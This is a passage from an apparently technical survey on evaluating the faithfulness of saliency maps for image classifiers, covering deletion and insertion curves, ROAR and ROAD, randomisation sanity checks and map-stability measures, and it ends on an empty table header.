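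Deletion removes the most relevant pixels first (MoRF). Some researchers also remove the least relevant first (LeRF), and with a good map the output then stays high for as long as possible. Insertion is LeRF removal run backwards, provided both use the same filling. For example, restoring the top 10 of 100 patches to an empty image gives the same picture as removing the bottom 90 from the full one. In practice the fillings usually differ, because the standard set by Petsiuk and colleagues is a constant colour for deletion and a blurred copy of the image for insertion.

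### When two patches carry the same evidence

A small example shows how the two curves can disagree. Suppose an image has four patches, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each with the value 1 if present and 0 if removed, and the class score is

$$0.1 + 0.8\,\max(a, b).$$

Patches $a$ and $b$ might be a dog's two ears, either of which is enough to keep the network's score at 0.9, while $c$ and $d$ are background. If a map ranks the patches $a, b, c, d$, the score during deletion goes 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1. The trapezoid rule averages each neighbouring pair of scores, giving 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, and the mean of these averages is the area under the curve, 0.40. During insertion the score goes 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, and the area is 0.80.

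| Ranking | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| a, c, b, d | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| c, d, a, b | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Average of all orders | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The ranking $a, c, b, d$ puts a piece of background above an ear, but it still gets the best possible insertion area because the score reaches its maximum as soon as $a$ appears. Its deletion area is barely better than chance because the score stays high until both ears are removed. A ranking does well on insertion if any sufficient evidence comes early, but it does well on deletion only if every copy of that evidence comes early.

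Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) derive in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* that the two areas are equivalent when both tests use the same filling. But their formula for deletion always keeps the highest-ranked pixels, so it describes LeRF removal. The first two rows of the table are a counterexample to the equivalence for the deletion test of Petsiuk and colleagues.

An occlusion map hides only one patch at a time, so in this example it would give all four patches zero importance, although $a$ and $b$ carry all the evidence. The Shapley value gives each ear 0.4.

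Redundancy of this kind occurs in real photographs. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into 49 patches and searched for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90 per cent of a CNN's original confidence. For 80 per cent of the images, ten patches or fewer were enough. In 18 per cent, the widest search found two or more such sets with no patch in common, and in 31 per cent it found sets that shared at most one patch. (The averages in the same paper imply higher rates than these, so the exact frequency is uncertain.)

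A map also gives only one ranking of the patches, which assumes that the best set of $n+1$ patches always contains the best set of $n$. Møller and colleagues call this assumption monotonicity and concede that it is arguably unrealistic for many models. If $a$ alone yields a score of 0.5, while $b$ and $c$ yield 0.9 together and 0 separately, then the best single patch is $a$ but the best pair is $b$ and $c$, so no single ranking can identify both.

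### Missing evidence or an unfamiliar picture?

A photograph with many pixels replaced by grey is out-of-distribution. The score may fall because the network has lost the evidence it was using or because it was not trained on such images, and the deletion curve looks the same in both cases.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the second effect can be. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, fell from 76.7 per cent to 0.5 per cent. They then trained a new ResNet-50 on photographs damaged in the same way, and it reached 63.5 per cent. Most of the information had therefore survived the damage, but the original network couldn't use it.

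Their remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), follows from this experiment. For each attribution method, they computed a map for every training and test image, replaced the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels with the average colour, trained new networks from scratch on the result, and recorded the test accuracy. A good method should make accuracy fall steeply. As controls, they included a random ranking and an edge filter, neither of which depends on the network at all. The table gives accuracies in per cent after removal of the top-ranked 90 per cent of pixels, averaged over five networks, on ImageNet and on two smaller collections, of dishes (Food-101) and bird species (Birdsnap):

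| Ranking | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.7 | 84.5 | 66.7 |
| Random | 63.5 | 68.4 | 38.1 |
| Edge filter | 65.9 | 69.6 | 44.3 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 78.4 | 56.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1 | 8.3 | 12.4 |
| VarGrad | 10.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 |

Removing pixels at random did more harm than removing those that gradients or Integrated Gradients ranked highest. The last two rows are variants of SmoothGrad applied to plain gradients. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Both ignore the sign of the gradient. This explains part of their success, because a signed ranking puts strongly negative pixels last even though they may matter just as much. But squaring a single map without averaging did only slightly better than random, and Hooker and colleagues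 could not fully explain the rest of the variants' success.

ROAR addresses the objection about unfamiliar images by retraining the network, but this means it tests a different network from the one the maps explain. Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network too. If it doesn't drop, the pixels may have been useless, or the new network may have found the same information elsewhere. In the four-patch example, suppose the original network relied on $a$ alone. A correct map would rank $a$ first, but a network retrained without $a$ would learn to use $b$ and lose no accuracy.

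Their demonstration on artificial data contains a similar ambiguity. Each example has 16 features,

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10},$$

where the label depends on the sign of $z$, and $\mathbf{a}$ is non-zero for only four of the features. The other twelve contain nothing but noise. When Hooker and colleagues removed those twelve first, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining but held steady with it, and they concluded that retraining exposes a bad ranking. Yet the twelve features share the noise $\eta$ with the other four, which makes them suppressors, and a least-squares model uses them to subtract that noise. Removing them really does break the original model. The curve with retraining is right about which features contain the label, while the one without retraining reflects what the model had learned to use.

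Retraining also takes considerable computation. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 modified datasets and trained five networks on each. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 training runs to compare eight methods. This was impractical on ImageNet, so the experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures 32 pixels wide. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also resorted to CIFAR-10. When Integrated Gradients was used to choose which pixels to remove, accuracy did not drop until 70 per cent of them had gone. The paper also reports that smoothing the maps from its own method raised their ROAR performance to about that of Grad-CAM. Smoothing adds no information about the network, so ROAR seems to favour smooth maps to some extent.

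### What the shape of the hole reveals

One result from Hooker and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the idea that ROAR measures the importance of pixels. On Birdsnap, networks retrained without the 90 per cent of pixels that ordinary SmoothGrad ranked highest still scored 65.0 per cent, and networks retrained on only the top 10 per cent scored 64.6 per cent. Both scores were almost as high as with the whole photograph, whereas a random tenth of the pixels gave about 38 per cent.

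Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, supply a likely explanation. Imagine a task in which a network must tell whether an object is on the left or the right of the picture. A good map marks the object, and the test paints over it in grey. The retrained network then learns that a grey patch on the left means "left", keeps its perfect accuracy, and makes the good map look worthless. Formally, let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image after filling, and write $I(\cdot\,;\cdot)$ for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Then

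$$\underbrace{I(x'; C)}_{\text{test result}} = \underbrace{I(C; x' \mid M)}_{\text{from pixel values}} + \underbrace{I(C; M)}_{\text{from the mask}} - \underbrace{I(C; M \mid x')}_{\text{correction}}$$

The test should measure only the contribution of the pixel values. The correction cancels the mask's contribution if the filled image doesn't show which pixels are missing. Filling them with a constant colour makes them easy to identify, so the correction is close to zero and nearly all of the mask's contribution stays in the result.

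To measure how much information about the class the masks contain, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, as black-and-white silhouettes. On CIFAR-10, it predicted the correct class almost 80 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for a network given the full images.

Their solution is to fill the gaps less conspicuously, by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The weights are 1/6 for the pixels beside, above and below it and 1/12 for the diagonal ones. Where neighbours are missing too, the procedure solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognise the filled areas by their smoothness.

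This filling made the test much more consistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by MoRF and by LeRF removal. With a constant colour and retraining, the two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.01. With the new filling, the correlation was 0.61. SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients had come last of four related methods under MoRF and first under LeRF, but now came first under both.

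Retraining also became largely unnecessary. Rankings with and without retraining now had a correlation of 0.84 under MoRF and 0.94 under LeRF, up from 0.15 and 0.09. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped it and named the result ROAD, for remove and debias. ROAD again tests the original network, and evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of 3,903.

However, averaging over neighbours removes information less completely. It can leave a blurred trace of the original, especially if the missing pixels are scattered. Agreement between MoRF and LeRF also doesn't prove that either is correct, since two tests can share a bias. Rong and colleagues add that perfect agreement might not be desirable, because an attribution method may be particularly good at finding irrelevant pixels.

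### Removing patches from a transformer: the breast-MRI study

In a vision transformer, a researcher can avoid choosing what to fill the removed patches with by blocking attention to them, so that they contribute nothing to the computation. This attention masking can only remove whole patches, not individual pixels, and it is impossible in a CNN, whose filters need a value at every position.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared attention masking with three ordinary ways of filling in removed pixels on breast MRI. Their 1,022 scans each showed a single breast and were labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They used 792 scans for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. The classifier was a transformer that processes a three-dimensional scan as a series of slices. Of the seven attribution methods they tested,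 Grad-CAM and HiResCAM use the gradient of one class score, while Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR combine that gradient with attention. The other two, last-layer attention and attention rollout, use only attention and do not depend on the class being explained.

Two of the fillings were a "black" and a "white" far outside the range of brightness in the test scans, and the third was the darkest value in each scan. For the class-specific methods, the deletion areas were as follows (lower is better):

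| Method | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black masking, Grad-CAM was almost indistinguishable from a random order, and their 95 per cent confidence intervals overlapped. With attention masking, the gap between them was more than twenty times as wide. Grad-CAM's area hardly changed between the two tests, but the random order's rose from 0.355 to 0.512. Apparently, a few extreme black patches disrupted the network wherever they were, while removing patches with attention masking did little harm unless those patches mattered. Black masking alone would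 have suggested that none of these methods worked.

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that rankings depend strongly on the replacement, but their own figures support a narrower claim. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout led under all four replacements, with differences between them that were well within the margin of error, and HiResCAM was always last of the five. What the replacement mainly changed was how clearly the methods stood out from chance. Filling with the darkest value in the scan separated Grad-CAM from random almost as well as attention masking did, so the worst problems may come from extreme colours rather than from constant ones. (The figures for GMAR need some caution, because the paper gives its area under attention masking as 0.412 in one place and about 0.445 in another.)

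In the insertion test with attention masking, Grad-CAM again scored highest at 0.637, followed by Gradient Attention Rollout at 0.621, HiResCAM at 0.583 and a random order at 0.505. Over the first 30 per cent of removals, which reflect only the top of each ranking, Gradient Attention Rollout (0.110) scored slightly better than Grad-CAM (0.117).

The study also compared class-specific with class-agnostic maps. Deletion tracks the probability of one class, so a method that knows which class is at stake has an advantage over a class-agnostic one. To put them on an equal footing, Poolpol and colleagues made class-agnostic versions of the gradient methods by averaging their maps over the three classes. With attention masking, this changed the results considerably:

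| Method | Deletion, class-specific | Deletion, class-agnostic | Insertion, class-specific | Insertion, class-agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 | 0.637 | 0.528 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 | 0.621 | 0.537 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 | 0.583 | 0.568 |
| Last-layer attention | n/a | 0.407 | n/a | 0.562 |
| Attention rollout | n/a | 0.413 | n/a | 0.565 |

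Class-agnostic Grad-CAM performed close to random and worse than both pure attention methods. Poolpol and colleagues infer that part of the class-specific methods' lead comes from using class information rather than from a better way of finding evidence. However, the averaged versions also use the absolute values of the gradients, whereas the originals drop negative values, so either the averaging or the absolute values could have hurt Grad-CAM.

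The results come from one task and one architecture, and the classifier was right on only 57 per cent of the test scans. The ranking of methods could differ for a stronger model, although maps of a weak model can be perfectly faithful. The appearance of a map was also a poor indicator of its score. On a malignant scan, all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion, but their scores differed widely.

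### Replacing pixels with adversarial ones

Another recent proposal keeps the image looking almost natural. An adversarial image is a copy with small changes to its pixels, which an algorithm has chosen to make the network fail. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, compute such a copy $x^{\text{adv}}$ for every test image and use it as the source of replacement pixels, with $M$ as the mask:

$$x' = (1 - M) \odot x + M \odot x^{\text{adv}}$$

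One test replaces pixels with adversarially changed ones, first in most-relevant-first (MoRF) order and then in least-relevant-first (LeRF) order. The strength of the changes is set so that accuracy falls to about chance when the whole image is adversarial. The area between the two accuracy curves should be large for a faithful map and zero for a random one, so a random map can be used to check the test itself.

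For their image experiments, Hsieh and colleagues used three CNNs for each of three datasets, which were photographs of pets, ImageNet and brain MRI scans. The random map had an average area of 0.000 under AIM, 0.022 under an adapted version of ROAD and −0.001 when they set pixels to zero. AIM thus removed a small bias from ROAD, but on images it had no such advantage over setting pixels to zero, which produced bias mainly in recordings of brain activity.

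Zeros did badly on the other check, which measures how well the rankings of attribution methods under MoRF and LeRF agree. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.62 for zeros, 0.49 for AIM and 0.76 for ROAD. Across the nine combinations of image dataset and network, the rankings agreed most under AIM in five and under ROAD in four, including all three on ImageNet. AIM did best in 30 of all 48 combinations, largely because of its results on sound and brain recordings. The choice of best method for images changed from Grad-CAM to the related SmoothGrad-CAM++, but under AIM the two differed by only 0.005, a small fraction of the variation between datasets.

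AIM requires access to the network's gradients and an attack on every image, which makes it slower than ROAD. It also changes what the test measures, because an adversarial pixel doesn't remove evidence and may add false evidence for another class. A steep fall in the score therefore shows that the map highlights the pixels where the network is easiest to mislead. These may often be the pixels it relies on, but Hsieh and colleagues leave tests against known evidence to future work.

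### How reliable are the scores?

Researchers developed all these variants because they doubted the original scores. One way to examine a score directly is to treat it like a psychological test and first check whether it gives consistent results. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) explains that consistency is necessary for a measurement to be valid, but not sufficient.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, ranked the attribution methods from best to worst on each image and measured how well the rankings agreed across images. Their statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any version of the tests was 0.48, for MoRF removal with the average colour as filling, and only when the methods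 included an edge filter. They conclude that the scores won't rank methods consistently on new images.

An average over thousands of images can be stable even if the ranking of methods varies from image to image, so this result doesn't invalidate every published ranking. But the method that scores best on average may be a poor choice for a particular image. Some of the variation could arise because different methods suit different images, and the alpha statistic can't separate that from noise in the score.

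Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, ranked nine real methods alongside three dummy maps: random values, an edge filter, and a blob in the centre of every image. The dummies don't use the network, so a sound faithfulness score should rank all three at the bottom. The researchers tested six such scores on 2,000 ImageNet images with two CNNs and on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with one. No score ranked the dummies consistently low. Deletion gave the random map a good rank on ResNet-50. Another score, which checks whether the output rises steadily as more important pixels appear, ranked the central blob best on one dataset and worst on the other.

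The good rank of the random map fits the objection about unfamiliar images. Deleting pixels in random order covers the picture in speckle, which can confuse a network sooner than a compact hole does. Stassin and colleagues observe that methods with scattered, pixel-sized detail usually outperform those that produce smooth blobs, and advise using deletion only to compare methods whose maps look alike. They also repeated the tests with black, white and two kinds of random filling. The correlation between rankings under different fillings was sometimes below 0.2 when they deleted individual pixels, but stayed above 0.85 when they removed patches of 14 by 14 pixels.

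Dummy maps can also exploit a score's formula. Average Drop multiplies the image by the map, which darkens the regions the map marks as unimportant, and measures how much the class probability falls. A map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged and gets a perfect score. A composite score called ADCC is meant to prevent this. It combines Average Drop with a penalty for highlighting too much and a measure of whether the map stays the same when the method runs again on the darkened image. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) tests ADCC with a map that is 0.5 everywhere except at two pixels. This map halves the image's brightness, which changes networks' predictions little, and it counts as only half active. On 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, it scored about as well on ADCC as real methods did.

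The same map scored low on ROAD, because a map with almost no differences between pixels has no meaningful order. Two maps that rank the pixels alike get the same ROAD score, even if one has a sharp peak and the other spreads its values widely. Domeniconi and colleagues therefore replace Average Drop with ROAD in the composite and keep the other two components, which depend on the size of the values.

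Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025), in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, go further and conclude from their own experiments that existing evaluations do not compare maps fairly or meaningfully. That seems too sweeping for tests that include a random control and carefully replace the removed pixels. One such test, in the breast-MRI study, clearly separated several methods from chance.

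### Maps trained to score well

A network can learn to produce maps that optimise the deletion and insertion areas. Both tests rank the pixels, however, and a ranking changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient to train on. Two papers from 2026 therefore replace the hard ranking with a smooth approximation during training.

Schinagl and colleagues trained a network to explain a ViT on ImageNet. Its maps had an average deletion area of 0.138 and an insertion area of 0.611, compared with 0.286 and 0.498 for Grad-CAM. Training the network for three more steps on the test image improved these to 0.122 and 0.649, the best of the methods they compared. Møller and colleagues trained a similar network for each of four classifiers and scored the maps by insertion area minus deletion area. Their maps averaged 0.494, against 0.422 for RISE, and ranked first on three classifiers but fifth on the CNN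 VGG16.

Optimising the areas under these curves is the most direct way to get a good map if importance is defined as whatever moves the curves. But if the areas are an imperfect measure of faithfulness, training may also have improved the scores by exploiting the measure's flaws. Schinagl and colleagues recognised that their own explainer, if allowed to choose individual pixels, might learn patterns that exploit weaknesses in the classifier's architecture. They therefore made it rank whole regions, varied the size and position of the regions at random, and penalised isolated peaks.

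The result still depends on what replaces the missing pixels. On ConvNeXt, a CNN, the method of Møller and colleagues beat RISE by 0.20 when the replacement was black and by 0.06 when it was a blurred copy of the image, although the order of the methods stayed the same. They had trained with both replacements, along with random noise, so that the maps would not depend on any one of them. A score that the maps were not trained on is better evidence. Schinagl and colleagues report that their maps also did well on ROAD and on a comparison with object outlines, though that comparison measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

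## Altering the model or the image to see whether the map responds

Some removal scores ranked an edge filter or a central blob highly, although neither depends on the network being explained. Researchers can check for that defect directly by changing the network and seeing whether the map changes too. They can also make a change that shouldn't matter and see whether the map stays the same.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

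In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) started with a trained network and its map of an image. They replaced the weights of the top layer, which computes the class scores, with random numbers and computed the map again. Then they randomised the next layer down as well, and so on until no trained weights were left. At every step they measured how similar the new map was to the original. Random weights contain nothing the network has learned, so a map that reflects what it learned should change. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

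They measured the similarity between two maps in several ways. Rank correlation compares the order of the pixels when ranked by attribution, and they calculated it with and without the attributions' signs. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches. Another measure compares the directions of edges.

In the companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels at random and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

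Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, which produces crisp, detailed maps. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies those maps by Grad-CAM. Neither method's maps changed, however many layers were randomised. With shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still gave positive importance to most of a handwritten digit.

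On Inception v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, the signed rank correlation for Integrated Gradients fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but in the map of absolute values the bird in the example photograph remained recognisable for several more stages. This is probably because Integrated Gradients multiplies an average gradient by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so the map keeps some of the photograph's structure. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that this multiplication carries the image's structure into the map whatever the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues warn that if a network had been trained on random labels, an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

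### How a random network produces a clear picture

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that guided backpropagation approximately reconstructs the image when the weights are random. Their simplest network has one layer of filters, a ReLU, and a weighted sum that gives the class score. Let $y$ be a small patch of the image, $w_i$ the filters, and $V_i$ the weight that connects filter $i$'s response at that patch to the class score. Up to scale, the patch's contribution to the map is

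$$\sum_i h(V_i)\, w_i\, \mathbf{1}[w_i^\top y > 0],$$

where the last factor keeps only the filters that respond to the patch. For a plain gradient, $h(V_i) = V_i$. For guided backpropagation, $h(V_i) = \max(V_i, 0)$.

A random filter that responds to an image patch resembles it slightly more than a filter that doesn't respond. Guided backpropagation adds up many responding filters with positive weights, so their random parts average out and a likeness of the patch remains. In a plain gradient, positive and negative weights are equally common, so the likeness also cancels, leaving only noise. The class affects the sum only through $V_i$. For each class, guided backpropagation keeps a random half of the filters, so the maps look much the same across classes. About a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours are enough for a close reconstruction.

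The proof covers random weights, which training changes. But Nie and colleagues also applied guided backpropagation to a trained VGG-16, and the map for a photograph of a tabby cat was almost identical whichever class they chose. Other researchers have turned this observation into a separate test. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which studies classifiers of satellite and aerial images, describes a version that leaves the weights unchanged and calculates the SSIM between the maps for two classes.

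### Objections to the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that noise improves a method's result. SSIM is a product of two factors, and for patches $A$ and $B$ of the two maps the second is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the whole score is close to zero. A method that returned fresh random noise every time would therefore do about as well as possible. Gradient maps are noisy, so noise may account for some of their success.

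The choice of measure also matters for Grad-CAM. Adebayo and colleagues say it passes, but on Inception v3 its SSIM stayed as high as that of guided backpropagation, which they say fails.

Binder and colleagues' second objection is that randomising the network from the top layer down leaves much of its behaviour in place. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above can't either, so the grass should stay unimportant in a faithful map. Strongly active units also tend to remain influential. Suppose a layer has two equally large groups of units, one at least ten times as active as the other, and the next layer gets new random weights. When the more active group's total contribution is positive, their formula gives at most a 3 per cent chance that the less active group contributes more.

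Skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer, preserve even more. Binder and colleagues randomised a single late layer in a ResNet-34, and the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original ones. Because the network had changed little, its maps should have stayed similar too.

They also compared the randomisation test with a removal test on 1,000 ImageNet images, in which they replaced the highest-ranked regions with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, although guided backpropagation had done much worse under randomisation. This comparison is weaker evidence than the proofs, because blurring removes texture and so may favour methods that reproduce the image's texture, and because several of the researchers had helped to invent relevance propagation.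 They conclude that randomisation can show whether a map responds to the weights at all, but can't rank the methods that pass.

*Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) uses a pass-or-fail test that counts a method as sensitive to a layer if the SSIM falls below 0.99, a threshold that even a tiny change would meet.

The result also depends on the task. In a picture of a handwritten digit on a black background, even a random network may respond mainly to the digit, which is also what the trained network's map should highlight. The two maps will then look alike even if the method works correctly. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) therefore designed tasks in which the correct map for the trained network differs from what a random network would highlight. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso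 and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed the test, as did the plain gradient.

Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map should depend on the model, but worry that this requirement may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. A method that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator would depend on every weight but explain nothing. Small changes to a method can also turn a fail into a pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports that relevance propagation passes once each pixel's attribution for the chosen class competes with its attributions for the other classes.

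### Revised tests and recent results

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two revisions. One, the smooth version, randomises the model from the bottom layer upwards and averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them. As expected, gradient methods did worse once averaging had removed some of their noise. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that averaging can remove therefore explains only a small part of the original differences.

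The efficient version doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the values of each map into bins and calculates the entropy $\xi = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$. With $e$ for the original map and $\hat{e}$ for the map after all the weights have been randomised, the score is

$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

A positive score means the map became more disordered, as it should for a random network. Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods on four combinations of dataset and CNN. No method was consistently best, and the maps of fully random networks were all less disordered than random values.

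This version avoids the bias towards noise but introduces another weakness. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that measures calculated only from a map's values give no information about where those values are. If randomisation moved a highlighted patch from a dog's face to the sky, the entropy would stay the same, so the score would be zero.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers chosen at random, and adds a test of whether the map changes when the image's pixels are shuffled. It applies both tests to CNNs and pretrained vision transformers, though with only 32 images.

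Some new methods still fail the original test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduces SplitLRP, a form of relevance propagation. After the last three layers of a VGG16 were randomised, the rank correlation between the old and new SplitLRP maps was about 1.00. Under Binder and colleagues' argument, some similarity is expected because the lower layers were intact. But that argument can't easily justify an unchanged ranking, since the altered network's class scores are arbitrary.

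The choice of similarity measure also affects results on transformers. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the layer-by-layer test on HiT, a transformer designed to be interpretable. HiT's maps changed greatly, but they stayed more similar to the originals by Pearson correlation than by rank correlation. Møller and colleagues report that the explainer they trained on insertion curves also passes the test.

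*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the calculations behind the maps instead. It describes gradients and relevance propagation, in both CNNs and transformers, as sets of weighted paths from the output back to the pixels, and measures the distance between two such sets. This distance separated trained from randomised networks even where their maps looked alike, because different paths can end at the same pixels. A method's calculations can therefore change with the weights while the map looks much the same. The distance may help researchers who design methods, but someone who sees only the heatmaps still can't tell the two networks apart.

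### Changes that should not matter

Some changes to a network and its input leave its behaviour exactly the same. The two digit networks in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, by Kindermans and colleagues, are an example, because a different bias in the second network's first layer cancels the constant $m$ added to its images:

$$f_2(x + m) = f_1(x).$$

The two networks have identical gradients, but multiplying the gradient by the input gives different maps because one network's input is $x$ and the other's is $x + m$.

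In *Interpretation of neural networks is fragile* (2017), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou instead altered the image, making changes too small for a person to notice that left the predicted class the same but produced a very different map. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), Dombrowski and colleagues altered images so that the map resembled a picture of their choice while the network's output stayed nearly constant. They traced the problem to the network's curvature, or how fast its gradient changes as the image changes, and reduced it by replacing ReLU with the smooth function softplus. Kokhlikyan and colleagues also found that smoother functions made explanations more reliable, on a score that compares attributions with the effects of altering the input.

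Heo, Joo and Moon, in *Fooling neural network interpretations via adversarial model manipulation* (2019), retrained a network so that its maps highlighted misleading regions across a whole dataset, while its accuracy hardly fell. A developer could use the same technique to hide a shortcut from an auditor who relies on heatmaps.

### What stability scores measure

A common measure of robustness is max-sensitivity, the largest change in the map $\Phi$ that any small change to the image can cause:

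$$\max_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \|\Phi(x') - \Phi(x)\|$$

Here $r$ is the largest change allowed. Researchers usually estimate the maximum by trying random changes, which can miss the worst case that a deliberate attack would find. Average sensitivity uses the mean instead of the maximum, and Møller and colleagues' explainer scored well on it.

The central blob gets a perfect stability score of zero, and real methods have a milder form of the same problem. In *There is More to Attention*, Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) compared seven methods on a vision transformer that classifies photographs of Mexican buildings. On one of their two stability scores, where lower is better, the best two methods were the researchers' own (1.76) and attention rollout (2.34). These were the only two that ignore the class being explained, which removes one reason for a map to change. The least stable method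 scored 13.5, but its insertion area of 0.867 equalled that of the most stable one.

An unstable map can also be correct. For a model that outputs the larger of two inputs, $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the gradient at $(1.00, 0.99)$ is $(1, 0)$, because only $x_1$ affects the output there. At $(0.99, 1.00)$ it is $(0, 1)$. The input has moved by 0.014 and the map by 1.41, a hundred times as far, yet each map describes the model correctly at its own point. If the instability is a problem, the remedy is to change the model, because changing the method to make the map steadier would hide how the model behaves.

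### Training a network to have steadier maps

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, tried that remedy. They first considered a model with one layer, $f(x) = H(w^\top x)$, for which the change in the gradient map has an upper limit:

$$\|\Phi(x') - \Phi(x)\| \le \sup_z |H''(z)|\,\|w\|^2\,\|x' - x\|$$

The second derivative $H''$ is the curvature of $H$, so a model with less curvature has steadier maps. The bound for Integrated Gradients also depends on the slope of $H$ and the distance to the baseline.

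To make larger networks less sensitive, they used adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial copies of the training images. They combined this with feature-map smoothing, in which a block near the start of the network blurs each feature map, mixes the blurred maps and adds the result to the originals. They compared ordinary, adversarial and smoothed adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet).

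They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels have equal importance and 1 if a single pixel has all of it. For stability they used two measures. One was the SSIM between the maps of an image and a noisy copy. The other, relative output stability, divides the relative change in the map by the change in the class scores and takes the worst case among nearby images with the same predicted class. Lower values are better. The table gives averages over 1,000 test images that all three networks classified correctly:

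| Dataset and method | Gini, ordinary | Gini, adversarial | Gini, smoothed | Output stability, ordinary | Output stability, adversarial | Output stability, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
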